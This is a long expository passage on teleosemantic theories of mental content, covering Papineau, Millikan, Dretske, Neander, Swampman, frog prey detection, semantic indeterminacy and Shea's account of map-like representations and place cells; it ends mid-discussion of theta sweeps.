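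2. A belief's content is the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires it works with.

Suppose that a desire for food and a certain belief together send you to the fridge. The trip will satisfy the desire if there is food in the fridge, so that is what the belief represents. This way of working out a belief's content from what would satisfy a desire comes from an older idea called success semantics, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1927 and which J. T. Whyte revived in 1990. On that view, a belief is true exactly when acting on it would get you what you want. Unlike Ramsey and Whyte, Papineau required the desires to have an evolutionary purpose.

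The connection between truth and success gives the theory much of its appeal. If you know only what goes on inside a fisherman's head, you may be able to predict that he will put his lobster traps in a certain bay. To predict whether he will catch any lobsters, you also need to know whether his belief about the bay is true. Papineau thinks this is the real use of talking about content, since an account of the causes and effects inside the fisherman could already explain how his body moves.

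One difficulty is that nobody acts on a single belief. The trip to the fridge also depends on beliefs about where the fridge is and whether you can walk there. Papineau therefore applies the rule to whole sets of beliefs and then compares the sets. Suppose that on Monday you act on the belief about food and a belief that the fridge is in the kitchen. On Tuesday, after someone has moved the fridge, you act on the same belief about food and a belief that the fridge is in the hall. Success requires food in the fridge on both days, but it requires the fridge to be in the kitchen only on Monday, so comparing the two sets can separate what each belief contributes.

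Novel desires are another problem for the view that use fixes content. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the case of John, who wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia. Nobody has had this desire before, so it can't have been selected for its effects. Other desires can't bring about what they are for. Wanting sunny weather doesn't make the sun shine, and wanting to change the past can't change it. The desire for suicide is also a problem, because suicide could hardly have helped anyone's ancestors.

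Papineau can reply that desires have parts. If simpler beliefs and desires give content to the concepts of burying, phones and trees, John can combine those concepts in a new way, as a bee combines a new length with a new angle. Papineau's example is the thought that old tables make good toothpicks, which probably no one had had before he wrote it down. Concepts such as "table" could get their functions from learning, if learning keeps some responses because of their effects and drops others. Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that Millikan's notion of derived function can also handle novel contents, and that critics who doubt this have misunderstood it. The strategy is sensible, but it still needs an account of how a concept gets its content from the few basic attitudes in which it first appears. John's plan for his phone is also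 much harder to explain this way than a bee's combination of two numbers.

The remaining problem is that true beliefs don't guarantee success, because success also depends on conditions the agent has no beliefs about. Even if everything you believe about the fridge is true, you will go hungry if the floor collapses or the air runs out. One could add every such condition to the belief's content, but then an ordinary belief about food would also represent the floor as sound. Alternatively, one could say that true beliefs guarantee success only when background conditions hold. That requires a way to tell which conditions are background without already knowing what the belief is about. If the presence of food counted as background too, the belief would have no content left. Simon Blackburn and Bence Nanay have each proposed a repair, but philosophers have not settled on one. Papineau's later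 theory treats beliefs and desires as a special case of a general scheme of producers and consumers, close to Millikan's.

### A duplicate with no past

Millikan and Papineau both make content depend on what happened long ago. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined a case that makes this look strange. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It reduces him to his elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy, and nobody notices a difference.

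On standard teleosemantic theories, Swampman has no beliefs or desires and sees nothing. Nothing ever selected his parts for their effects, so they have no functions, and states with no functions have no contents. The same is true of simpler creatures. If lightning made a duplicate of a desert ant beside the original, the duplicate would run home just as directly, but its vector would not represent the nest's location, either correctly or incorrectly.

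Most people find it hard to accept that Swampman's states lack content, and thinking about consciousness makes it harder. Many philosophers hold that what someone is conscious of at a given moment depends only on their physical state at that moment. If so, Swampman can have a sensation of red. It would then presumably seem to him that something is red, which looks like a state with content. Some teleosemanticists deny that consciousness depends only on present physical states. Others, including Neander, accept that Swampman might be conscious but deny that this requires content.

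Neander has also tried to explain the intuition away. In nature, anything as intricately organised as an eye is the result of selection, so we get used to inferring a function from the appearance of design. We make the same inference about Swampman's eyes, but in this imaginary case it is mistaken. This explanation is plausible for functions but less persuasive for content, because someone could agree that Swampman's eyes are not *for* anything and still insist that he sees the water around his feet.

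Her other reply is that the nature of a thing need not be obvious to people who can recognise it. There can't be water without H₂O, though in 1700 it was natural to think there could be. The hidden nature of representation would be a history, which is not unusual in biology. Biologists define a species by descent, so Swampman is not a member of *Homo sapiens*, however human he looks.

Millikan, in *On Swampkinds* (1996), agrees about species but asks why it matters. She argues that the dispute isn't merely verbal, unlike William James's example of whether a man circling a tree "goes round" a squirrel that keeps its belly towards him. Her argument relies on real kinds, groups whose members resemble one another for a reason, so that what we learn from some applies to others. You and Davidson belong to one real kind because you share an ancestry, and Davidson and Swampman belong to another because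 they have the same internal structure. But no real kind narrower than "physical object" contains both you and Swampman. You could still reason that humans salivate, so Davidson does, so his duplicate does. Each step is sound, but nothing about humans in general *causes* Swampman to resemble them. In *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, Millikan takes the same view of minds that share only a functional description, so human, Martian and robot psychology would be separate sciences.

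This shows that psychologists could exclude Swampman from their subject without being arbitrary. It doesn't show that he lacks thoughts, since on Millikan's own view Martians might have a psychology too. Her second argument bears more directly on whether he has thoughts. It challenges the view that Swampman's thoughts are about Davidson's wife because he is disposed to have them when he meets her. He might also have them when he meets her sister in a dim garden, or a lookalike who now lives in Australia, and he might not have them if she wore a good disguise. To say which possible meetings count, we need a notion of normal conditions. For Davidson we can look at the conditions in which he learned to recognise his wife, but Swampman has never learned anything. This is a strong challenge to the view that his present dispositions give his thoughts the same contents as Davidson's. It is weaker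 against the more modest claim that he represents the wetness of the water he is standing in.

Papineau has changed his mind about Swampman more than once. At first he agreed that a good theory could overrule the intuition. Then a student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople, given that they had no plans or projects. It clearly would not. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman* (2001), Papineau therefore argued that the intuition could be correct but irrelevant. Teleosemantics concerns what plays the role of belief in the actual world, just as chemistry identifies what plays the role of water. A thirsty traveller in an imaginary desert would gladly drink a liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different composition, but this is no evidence that water is not H₂O. On this view, merely possible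 Swamppeople might even have beliefs, but if there were plenty of real ones, teleosemantics would be false. Peters, in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* (2014), replied with a version of the objection that does not rely on a fictitious creature.

Peter Schulte found a different weakness in the comparison with water. Being H₂O explains why water boils and freezes as it does. Water is also the only liquid that covers 71 per cent of the earth's surface, but that property doesn't explain how it boils or freezes, so nobody thinks it is what water *is*. Schulte argued that a history of selection looks more like the second property, because what a brain state can do now depends on its present physical make-up, and Swampman has the same make-up as Davidson.

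In *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* (2022), Papineau argues that the nature of a kind has to explain why its typical features occur together across all its members, rather than how each member works. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have sharp senses and large mouths and can swoop, because the same selective pressures acted on them separately. Representational systems also share a cluster of features. They have producers and consumers, use a range of related states for a range of circumstances, recognise the same thing from varied stimuli, build complex representations from simpler ones and adjust through learning. They evolved many times, so selection again explains the cluster. Papineau concludes that being a product of such selection is what makes something a representational system, and that Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent".

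This is a good answer to Schulte's claim that only a present physical property could unify the kind. But a critic can accept the explanation and say that it concerns only how representation usually comes about, and that Swampman would have the same abilities by accident. Papineau himself concedes that histories may add little to our understanding of how representation works today, and that theories of function that leave out history can be perfectly productive.

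### Functions without history

Bence Nanay has developed one such theory. Roughly, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. An internal state that directly guides action then represents a feature if the organism would benefit from the state carrying information about that feature. Swampman's states count as representations as soon as he exists, because information about the water and the dry bank would help him. Biologists could also identify what an animal's states represent without reconstructing its evolutionary past. The theory allows for malfunction too, since a damaged organ can be unable to do what would benefit the organism.

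But many things would be beneficial. A desert ant would do better if its home vector also carried information about where lizards were waiting, yet the vector is not about lizards. Nanay therefore has to count only possibilities suitably close to how the vector actually works, which brings back Millikan's question about which possible circumstances matter. Papineau also points out that functions defined only by present or future benefits can't explain why a trait exists, whereas selected functions can. Justin Garson, another critic of Nanay's approach, titled a 2019 paper "There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function".

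Gualtiero Piccinini defines functions as regular contributions to an organism's biological goals: survival, development, reproduction and helping others. A sensory state represents a fact if its producer has the function of generating the state so that it carries information about that fact, and if the state can guide behaviour with respect to that fact. On this theory, a biologist can learn what an organ is for mainly by studying what it regularly does in a population.

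The difficulty is choosing the population. Suppose a disease blinds nearly every member of a species. If only living animals count, their eyes no longer contribute regularly to anything, so the eyes have lost their function and nothing is wrong with the blind animals. Piccinini can avoid this by letting the population extend into the past, as he and Corey Maley allow, but then the theory needs some history after all. The theory's implications for Swampman are also unclear. If he belongs to the human population, his eyes have the same function as anyone else's, but if he is a population of one, they have not yet had time to contribute regularly to anything.

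## Can what a state is supposed to respond to fix what it represents?

Millikan and Papineau start from what an animal does with a state and work out what had to be true for that behaviour to succeed. Fred Dretske starts instead from the conditions that cause the state.

### From indicating to having the function of indicating

Dretske's basic notion is indication. A state $R$ indicates a condition $C$ if $C$ obtains and, given suitable background conditions, the probability of $C$ given $R$ is one. When a car's fuel gauge works, a needle at the halfway mark indicates that the tank is half full. If a wire corrodes and the needle sticks there while the tank empties, the needle stops indicating how much petrol there is, but it doesn't indicate anything false. Indication can't be wrong, so it can't be the same thing as representation, which can be.

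Dretske allowed for error by proposing that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and misrepresents when that condition doesn't hold. The stuck needle still has the function of indicating the fuel level, just as a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin. A designer gives the gauge its function, while natural selection or learning gives an animal's internal states theirs.

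Requiring a probability of one causes trouble if, say, one in fifty of the specks that made ancestral frogs snap was a drifting seed. The frogs' signal then never made food certain, so selection can't have favoured it for indicating food in Dretske's sense. Dretske could count the absence of seeds as a background condition, but he would then need a principled way to decide what belongs in the background. Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, uses a looser definition, on which a detector indicates $F$ if it is more likely to be on when $F$ is present than in general, and this is no accident. On this definition, the frogs' signal can indicate food even though some specks are seeds, but it also indicates a great many other things.

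### Magnetic north or oxygen-free mud?

Dretske saw a deeper problem in the case of certain aquatic bacteria that have to avoid oxygen. They contain magnetosomes, tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* (1981) explains that in the northern hemisphere the field points down as well as north, so a bacterium that swims north along it heads for the mud. Where the field dips 60 degrees below horizontal, a bacterium that swims 10 mm along it ends up about 8.7 mm deeper.

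Someone with a bar magnet can lead these bacteria upwards to their deaths. Dretske was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and this is an example only if the magnetosomes have the function of indicating where the oxygen-free sediment is. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have performed it correctly, because the bar magnet has changed that direction. The history of the bacteria is consistent with either function. Magnetosomes led earlier bacteria to the sediment by lining them up with the field, so selection for indicating the sediment was also selection for indicating the field.

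Artiga, in *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, defends the view that many simple detectors are genuine representations. But even if bacteria represent nothing, the same problem arises for human vision. When you see a chair across the room, your visual state depends on the chair only through reflected light and activity in your retinas. Yet you see a solid object that you could walk over to and sit on.

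Adding another sense doesn't settle what the state represents either. If the bacteria could also find the mud by swimming away from light, their state might still have the function of indicating "magnetic north or dimmer light", which are signals of the mud, not the mud itself.

In 1986 Dretske proposed that a creature's state has definite content only if the creature can learn any number of new ways to detect the same object. If an animal can always learn another sign of food, such as a new smell or sound, there is no fixed list of signals for its state to be about, and the food is the only thing that stays the same.

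Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, supports this with an imaginary frog that swallows some airgun pellets and then learns not to snap at specks that follow the pop of a gun. If the frog's signal means only that something small, dark and moving is present, the frog now fails to register such a thing every time it ignores a pellet. Learning would have made it better at feeding itself but worse at representing its surroundings. It seems more natural to say that the signal was about flies or food all along, and that the frog has become better at detecting them.

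Peter Schulte pointed out to Bergman that the signal's content might instead have changed from "a small, dark, moving thing" to "a small, dark, moving thing with no pop before it". The list of triggers is finite at any given time, so the signal could be about whatever is on the current list. Dretske could rightly reply that this leaves out why the frog learned to ignore pellets but not flies. But the explanation is that flies feed the frog and pellets don't, which is the kind of fact Millikan uses to fix content.

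The learning requirement also rules out innate perceptual states, which seem able to represent distant objects without learning. By 1988 Dretske had apparently dropped it as a general requirement, though he still thought content can explain behaviour only if the animal acquired it through learning. Without the requirement, his theory again could not explain why innate perceptual states represent the object rather than the light coming from it.

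### Neander's two conditions

Karen Neander tried to solve this problem without appealing to learning. She starts from the idea that sensory systems have the function of responding to certain things, where responding to something means being caused by it to change in a certain way. Her theory covers only sensory and perceptual representations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, a representation $R$ in a system $S$ has the content that $C$ is present, and not that some more proximal item Prox-$C$ is present, if it meets two conditions:

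1. Selection favoured $S$ for producing $R$s in response to $C$s.
2. If selection favoured $S$ for producing $R$s in response to both $C$s and Prox-$C$s, it favoured the response to Prox-$C$s because this was a means of responding to $C$s, and not the other way round.

(She adds a requirement about similarity between representations and what they represent.)

Suppose a dark speck passes a frog and casts a small image on its retina. Cells in the retina fire, and the frog's brain goes into state $R$. The first condition doesn't separate the speck from the image, because no frog could respond to specks without responding to their images. The second condition does, because responding to images was a means of responding to specks, and not the reverse. So $R$ is about the speck.

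The first condition also stops the content from extending too far. A frog's eye responds identically to a nutritious speck and a worthless one that looks the same. Selection can't have favoured the eye for a sensitivity it never had, so $R$ doesn't mean "food", let alone "uninfected food with no crow nearby".

Carolyn Price and Marc Artiga have each questioned whether the second condition is consistent with Neander's basic idea. One way to see the tension is to ask why responding to specks was the goal and responding to images only the means. Presumably, it was because specks were often food and images never were. But by that standard, responding to specks was itself only a means of getting food. Neander can still say that the state represents the speck rather than food, because the eye is not sensitive to nutrition. Her theory then relies on benefit to choose the speck over the image, but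 on causal sensitivity to choose the speck over food. Schulte thinks the second condition and the basic idea are compatible, but that the theory gives the wrong contents in some imaginary cases and arguably in some real cases of smell. He has proposed a modified version.

Another objection is that some perceptual states seem to represent things that don't cause them. Todd Ganson argues that the visual system estimates distance partly from cues that are statistically but not causally related to distance.

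Stand-ins often aren't caused by what they stand in for. An ant's walk causes both its distance from the nest and the value of its home vector, but the distance doesn't cause the value. In the T-maze, the light sets the robot's switch and the reward has no effect on it. If a state could be about only the things that cause it, the vector would be about the ant's strides and the switch would be about the light. Neander's theory is about perception, so she can set these cases aside, along with the thought of tomorrow, which no tomorrow has ever caused. As a result, her theory doesn't explain how a state can be about something absent that didn't cause it.

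### What the frog's visual system responds to

In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues published recordings from the frog's optic nerve. They were tempted to call one type of fibre "bug perceivers" (quoted in NYU's *Perception Lecture Notes*). These fibres did not respond when the team waved a large colour photograph of the frog's habitat in front of its eye, but they responded strongly when the team used a magnet to move a fly-sized object across the photograph. The frog behaves similarly. It will starve among motionless food but leap at any insect-sized object that moves like an insect.

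Later work showed that the frog's retina contains no detector specific to prey. The brain combines the outputs of several types of retinal cell. Researchers studied the resulting behaviour in toads by moving pieces of cardboard past them. Lengthening a strip in the direction it moved, like a crawling worm, made toads more likely to try to catch it, up to a point, while lengthening it across that direction made them less likely to. Some cells in the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, have the same preference. This preference depends on inhibition from a neighbouring region, and damaging that region makes both the cells and the toads much less selective.

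These findings make the content Neander assigns to the frog's state more precise. "Small, dark and moving" is shorthand for a particular combination of size, contrast and shape relative to movement. The damaged animals are also clear cases of error on her theory. Frogs with damage to the thalamus try to catch an experimenter's hand and even their own limbs, so their brains produce the prey signal in response to things that should not trigger it. A healthy frog that snaps at a pellet makes no such error, and Neander finds it strange to say that its visual system is wrong when it is working exactly as selection shaped it to. People often make mistakes without any malfunction, but Neander thinks this is because they learn and draw inferences, and a good inference can lead to a false conclusion.

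Real toads complicate this contrast because their recognition of prey is "partly modifiable by experience" (*Neuroethology of releasing mechanisms*, 2010). Toads that researchers feed by hand come to treat large moving objects, including the hand, as prey. Bergman describes the frog as unable to learn new ways to recognise prey, beyond some basic habituation, but these toads learn more than that. If the toad's signal still means "something small", the toad is wrong every time it takes a worm from a hand. Neander could say that learning has given the visual system a new response function, but then the signal's meaning has changed, as Schulte suggested for the frog that learned about the gun.

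Millikan doesn't dispute that physiology shows what the visual system is sensitive to, but she claims that the signal means "frog food" because the mechanism that catches prey needs food to be there. *How Frogs See the World* proposes testing such claims by whether they fit the best scientific explanations of animal behaviour, instead of by intuition. Neander and Schulte both think that Millikan's theory does badly on this kind of test. Vision scientists generally assume that a visual system represents an object's surface features before it represents deeper properties, such as being edible, but on Millikan's theory the frog's perception might represent only the deeper property. This is good evidence about the early stages of vision but weaker evidence about the later signal that triggers the snap, which could still be about food. Withrington (2024), in *Frogs recognize prey*, defends a "causal-behavioral"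 version of teleosemantics.

### The kimu

In 1992, Paul Pietroski invented imaginary creatures called kimu to separate what causes a state from what makes it useful. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers avoid them.

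On Millikan's theory, B means that there are no snorf around, because their absence made climbing useful. On Neander's theory, it means that something is red. If someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly approach it and get eaten. Millikan's theory implies that they misrepresented the place as safe, while Neander's implies that they correctly represented the flag as red. If a trick of the light makes a white rock on a safe hilltop trigger B, then B is correct on Millikan's theory and mistaken on Neander's.

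Pietroski thinks Millikan's result is absurd, because today's kimu may never have met a snorf and might not recognise one in front of them. Millikan accepts the result and asks how else a tortoise could think there is food in a certain direction, given that nobody can see nutritional value. Price adds that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. But seeing something can be a good reason too, since people climb hills for the view, and scientists may not use content to explain behaviour by giving good reasons for it.

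Snorf explain why there are so many kimu that climb hills, but red explains why a particular kimu climbs this hill this morning and why it would walk up to the flag. Anyone who wants content to explain what an individual animal does next has good reason to prefer "red". Millikan can still use "no snorf" to explain why climbing normally keeps kimu alive and why going to the flag does not.

### Why a history of success leaves several contents open

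Philosophers use "the indeterminacy problem" for several difficulties that need different answers. One is which item along the causal chain a state represents, such as the magnetic field or the mud, or the image or the speck. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* calls this horizontal indeterminacy, and uses "vertical indeterminacy" for the question of which of several properties of the same object the state represents.

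Jerry Fodor raised an extreme case of the choice between properties, in which everything small, dark and moving near frogs is a fly, and every fly is small, dark and moving. Snapping at flies would then help frogs exactly as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so we could describe the signal's function either way. An artificial agent's goal can be ambiguous in the same way if two things always coincided in its training. Neander can answer that properties that always occur together may still have different effects. The frog's eye responds to a thing's darkness and movement, not to its being a fly.

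Properties can also contribute jointly to selection without always occurring together. In Neander's example, a new form of haemoglobin spreads through an antelope population. It takes up more oxygen, which lets the antelopes graze on higher ground, where the pasture is richer. They are therefore better fed and have more young. Selection favoured the new form for all of these effects. Similarly, selection favoured the frog's detector because it responded to specks, which helped the frog to catch them and so get food. This remains true even if many specks are not food.

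Martínez shows mathematically why the detector's contribution to fitness can't decide between the descriptions. Suppose that out of every 100 specks a frog snaps at, 80 are flies worth 10 units of fitness each and 20 are debris, which costs 2 units each. If the signal is a fly detector, it scores 80 hits and 20 false alarms. If it is a speck detector, it scores 100 hits worth 7.6 units on average, with no false alarms. The total is the same:

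$$80 \times 10 - 20 \times 2 = 100 \times 7.6 = 760$$

Neander's theory favours reliability, which supports describing the frog's signal as a speck detector, while Millikan's favours the value of each correct signal, which supports describing it as a fly detector. Martínez thinks each approach tends to go too far, the first towards patterns on the retina and the second towards "something good for digestion". Papineau's later theory gives the content as "a flying insect", because he takes the specific function of the frog's catching mechanism to be catching flying insects. But Bergman asks why its function isn't to catch *non-poisonous* flying insects, since the frog has no other system for screening out poisonous ones.

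### Combining the candidates or explaining them

Nicholas Agar proposes combining the properties that caused the selection, so that the frog's signal means "small, dark, moving frog food". The signal is then wrong when a pellet triggers it, because a pellet isn't food. But it is unclear which properties to leave out. The flies that helped ancestral frogs were also free of poison, and Artiga objects that no scientist would attribute a content that included every such property. A theory also needs to do more than give one definite answer, since, as Neander remarked, a theory on which every mental state means "Today is Tuesday" would do that too.

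Martínez instead asks why the detectable and useful properties went together in the first place. Small, dark, moving things were often nutritious because flies reproduce, and their offspring share these properties. Some philosophers think that a natural kind is exactly this sort of thing, a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Martínez's procedure has three steps:

1. Start with the detectable and useful properties that explain why selection favoured the signal.
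2. Find the mechanism that has kept them together.
3. Add every other property that this mechanism keeps with them.

Martínez's procedure gives the kind *fly* as the content, so a frog that snaps at a pellet is wrong. But many mechanisms may keep the same properties together, and if the whole earth were one self-regulating system, the procedure might give "the earth" instead. Martínez therefore chooses the most specialised mechanism, the one whose cluster of properties is part of every other mechanism's cluster.

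This idea is attractive because it explains how a signal can depend on easily detected features but be about something more useful. It works best for an animal that eats one kind of thing. A frog that eats flies, moths and beetles benefits from several kinds that reproduce separately, so it is less clear which kind the procedure would pick out. The kimu are an even harder case, because hilltops offer both red sunrises and safety from snorf, but nothing like reproduction keeps these together.

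Artiga raises two further objections. The first is that the procedure doesn't exclude patterns of light on the retina, which also went together with food. The second is that an animal can presumably represent redness, which may not be a cluster of properties. Either everything that can be represented is such a cluster, which is hard to believe, or the procedure covers only some representations.

Artiga's own theory starts from Millikan's, which rules out light on the retina as the content because the consumer needs food and the frog can't digest light. The remaining candidates are properties that help explain the consumer's past success. The content is the property, or group of properties, among these that best explains why the others occur together. Artiga compares this to cystic fibrosis, which explains both a patient's inflamed lungs and his infertility, though neither symptom explains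 the disease. Likewise, being a mosquito explains why a dragonfly's prey is both small and nutritious, but being small doesn't explain why it is a mosquito.

This removes the need for a special theory of natural kinds. However, the set has to include the property of being a mosquito, which means an explanation of past success must mention that property. Artiga thinks good explanations do. But a dragonfly that catches something nutritious gets fed whatever species the prey is, which is why Millikan says "frog food" and not "fly". If she is right about what the explanation must mention, Artiga's theory can't select the fly either.

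### Is some indeterminacy harmless?

Perhaps none of these theorists has found the single correct content of the frog's signal because there isn't one. Papineau once held that creatures without beliefs and desires have no definite contents, and *From indeterminacy to normativity* (2025) likewise argues against treating indeterminacy as a flaw to eliminate. Bergman's *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (2024) develops the most detailed version of this view, on which the frog's signal has several contents at once. The table compares the theories on a pellet and on a piece of dangled meat, which frogs also leap at, assuming that the meat is small and dark.

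| Theory | What the frog's signal means | Is snapping at a pellet an error? | Is snapping at the meat an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske, without learning | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes | No |
| Papineau's later theory | A flying insect | Yes | Yes |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No | No |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving frog food | Yes | No |
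| Martínez, Artiga | A fly | Yes | Yes |
| Bergman | Several of these at once | In some respects | In some respects |

According to Bergman, each content gives one way in which a present use of the signal can resemble the uses that helped earlier frogs. A pellet resembles those frogs' prey in being a moving speck but not in being an insect, so error comes in degrees. The contents are also compatible, and we learn more about the signal from both than from either alone. The signal most reliably indicates "there is a speck", while "there is an insect" better explains why the frog snaps.

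Bergman's positive argument is that philosophers agree on what the frog does not represent, such as distant helicopters, but can't agree on one content among the plausible ones. Bergman thinks the best explanation is that there is no single right answer. The argument is suggestive, but people also disagree for a long time about hard questions that have answers. Bergman has given up another argument for the view, an analogy with vague words such as "tall". It is unclear whether "tall" means "over 180 cm" or "over 181 cm", but on Bergman's view the frog's signal definitely has each of its contents.

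The view has two drawbacks. People usually think of truth as all or nothing, so Bergman has to separate being correct from being true. In its simplest form, the view also counts "there is an image on my retina" among the contents, which almost nobody wants. Bergman leaves open whether to accept this or add a condition that excludes it.

It would be much worse if human beliefs were indeterminate in the same way. Bergman argues that they aren't, because many different signals can lead to a belief and we can use it for many different purposes. No one signal is always there for the belief to be about, and no one action's success conditions can fix its content. What all the uses have in common is that they normally succeed if the belief is true. (Martínez had argued in 2013 that teleosemantics leaves some remote beliefs indeterminate, such as a belief that there was food inside a volcano during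 an eruption. Bergman later admitted having overlooked this argument, but expects that teleosemantics can answer it.)

If Bergman is right about beliefs, the desert ant's home vector should be more determinate than the frog's signal. The ant sets the vector using several cues and can use it in several ways, each of which depends on the vector matching the real distance and direction between the nest and another place. This favours a content about places over one about steps or a single command to run. But the ant's cues may form a fixed list, and if so, Dretske's worry about a disjunction of signals applies to the ant as well.

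## How do map-like internal states represent?

A desert ant that has learned the way to two feeders can set out from one to search for the other, apparently by combining two stored vectors. A map allows such combinations for many places at once, because its use depends on how its parts relate to one another. The theories of content discussed so far mostly explain what a single state, such as the frog's prey signal, is about. In a map, relations among internal states might also represent relations among things in the world.

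### Four places and four states

Suppose corridors join four places, A, B, C and D, and an animal has four internal states, a, b, c and d. Each state becomes active when the animal is in the matching place. The states are also linked, so that activity in one triggers another after a delay of 10 milliseconds per metre of corridor.

| Corridor | Length | Link | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2 m | a to b | 20 ms |
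| B to D | 6 m | b to d | 60 ms |
| A to C | 3 m | a to c | 30 ms |
| C to D | 3 m | c to d | 30 ms |

The animal has walked each corridor on a different day but has never gone all the way from A to D. Now it is at A and there is food at D. When a becomes active, activity reaches d through c after 60 ms and through b after 80 ms. The animal can therefore choose the 6 m route through C over the 8 m route through B.

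This match between delays and distances is a structural correspondence. Let $f$ assign a place to each state, let $V$ be a relation among the states and let $H$ be a relation among the places. $V$ corresponds to $H$ if, for every pair of states,

$$V(v_i, v_j) \iff H(f(v_i), f(v_j))$$

Artiga (2026) defines a structural representation, roughly, as a mechanism that uses a correspondence between a set of vehicles and a target domain to accomplish some task. For example, if the relation $V$ between vehicles is "linked by a 30 ms delay", then the corresponding relation $H$ in the target domain is "joined by a 3 m corridor".

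Without the word "uses", the definition would cover almost anything. Suppose four pebbles are paired with the four places in any order, and a relation is defined to hold between two pebbles whenever a 3 m corridor joins their places. This relation matches the corridors perfectly, and a similar one exists for each of the 24 ways of pairing pebbles with places. The same is true of any four objects, so correspondence alone can't make the animal's states a map. One could allow only natural relations, such as distance or delay, but that restriction would need a reason and might exclude relations that brains use.

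### Shea's conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a general solution, which is to count only the correspondences that a cognitive system has the function of exploiting. The philosopher Nicholas Shea has worked this out in a theory called varitel semantics, and Shea (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defends it against three reviewers. The theory starts from what the whole system achieves. An outcome can help to fix content only if it is a "task function", which requires two things:

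1. Robustness: the system produces the outcome in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of relevant circumstances. A rat that can reach a feeding place from many starting points meets this condition. A ball that shakes at random until it rolls into a hollow does not, because it never adjusts to anything.
2. Stabilisation: having produced the outcome in the past helps to explain why the system still produces it. This can happen through natural selection, through learning from feedback, or because the outcome kept this particular organism alive.

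The system must also achieve the outcome by processing internal states that stand in a usable relation to the world. That relation may be correlation, as with an ordinary detector, or structural correspondence. For a structural correspondence to give states their content, it has to meet three more conditions:

3. Sensitivity: later processing responds systematically to the relation among the states.
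4. Significance: the matching relation in the world matters to the task.
5. Direct explanation: the correspondence itself helps to explain how the system achieves the outcome, without relying on a further correspondence with something else.

The pebbles fail the sensitivity condition, since nothing responds to the relation we defined among them. Shea thinks the honeybee's dance fails it too. Different dances match different directions in an orderly way, but a bee that follows a dance doesn't compare it with another. Each dance still represents the nectar's location, because it correlates with that location, but the relations between dances represent nothing.

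Shea's theory is meant to explain why correct representations lead to success. Suppose someone blocks the corridor from C to D, leaving only a 7 m detour. The delay between c and d is still 30 ms, so the animal goes through C and walks 10 m when it could have walked 8 m. It chooses poorly because its map misrepresents the distance between C and D. On this theory, a relation among states represents whatever relation in the world explains how such processing worked in the past. When that relation holds again, the same processing tends to work again. This explanation has empirical content because an experimenter could measure the delays, the corridors and the animal's choices separately.

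Shea's theory also shortens the history that content requires. He imagines a machine, assembled by chance when an earthquake hits a workshop, that moves along a bench and always stops at one spot. At first, stopping elsewhere would not be a mistake. But suppose the machine recharges from a power source at that spot. Reaching the spot has then helped to keep the machine going, so if a fault makes it stop elsewhere, it has failed. By the same reasoning, Swampman's internal states would have no content when lightning created him, but would acquire some once his behaviour had helped to keep him alive.

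A map can also represent a place that has never caused any of its states. Suppose the animal gains a fifth state, e, with a 40 ms link to b and a 20 ms link to d. Its position in the network makes it stand for the spot two-thirds of the way from B to D, even if no signal from that spot has ever activated it, just as an unlabelled dot on a paper map stands for a location. A theory that relies only on what causes a state could not assign e this content. Neander's theory of perception can account for such states because it also requires similarities among representations to match similarities among the things they represent.

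### Place cells

Place cells are the best-known candidates for a map in an animal's brain. They are neurons in the hippocampus, and each fires mainly when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. That alone would make them only a set of detectors. Shea's case for a map relies on the tendency of cells for nearby places to activate one another. It doesn't rely on the cells' physical arrangement, which doesn't match the layout of the places they respond to.

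Researchers can see this when the animal isn't moving. *Is there a pilot in the brain* describes replay, in which cells that fired along a path fire again in the same order, but within about 50 to 100 ms. Replay occurs in bats as well as rodents. *Replay and representation dynamics in the hippocampus of freely flying bats* reports recordings from six fruit bats, in which 990 of the 1,386 neurons active in flight were place cells. Many of the neurons active in flight also fired while the bats rested, often in a similar order but much faster.

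Shea suggests that a rat compares possible routes by running such sequences and picking the shortest, much as the animal in the corridors does. Elisabeth Camp, in *Organization and Structure in the Service of Systematicity* (2021), asked what more than place cells this would take. As Shea recounts, Camp distinguished three ways in which the cells could work:

- The rat stores a list of pairs, such as "A leads to C". Joint firing may have helped to create the list, but the rat now consults only the list.
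- The rat runs one chain of cells at a time and uses how long each chain takes.
- Activity spreads through the whole network at once, as in the corridor example.

Shea agrees that the first is not a structural representation and that only the third should be called a "cognitive map". He also concedes that much of the evidence about replay is consistent with the first.

### Do rats plan with these sequences?

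Sequences also occur while a rat moves. The theta rhythm is a cycle of activity in the hippocampus that repeats 6 to 12 times a second. Within each cycle, firing typically passes from cells for places at or behind the rat to cells for places ahead, a sequence called a "theta sweep". On a narrow track, it is hard to tell whether a sweep points to the rat's goal or just to where the rat is already heading.

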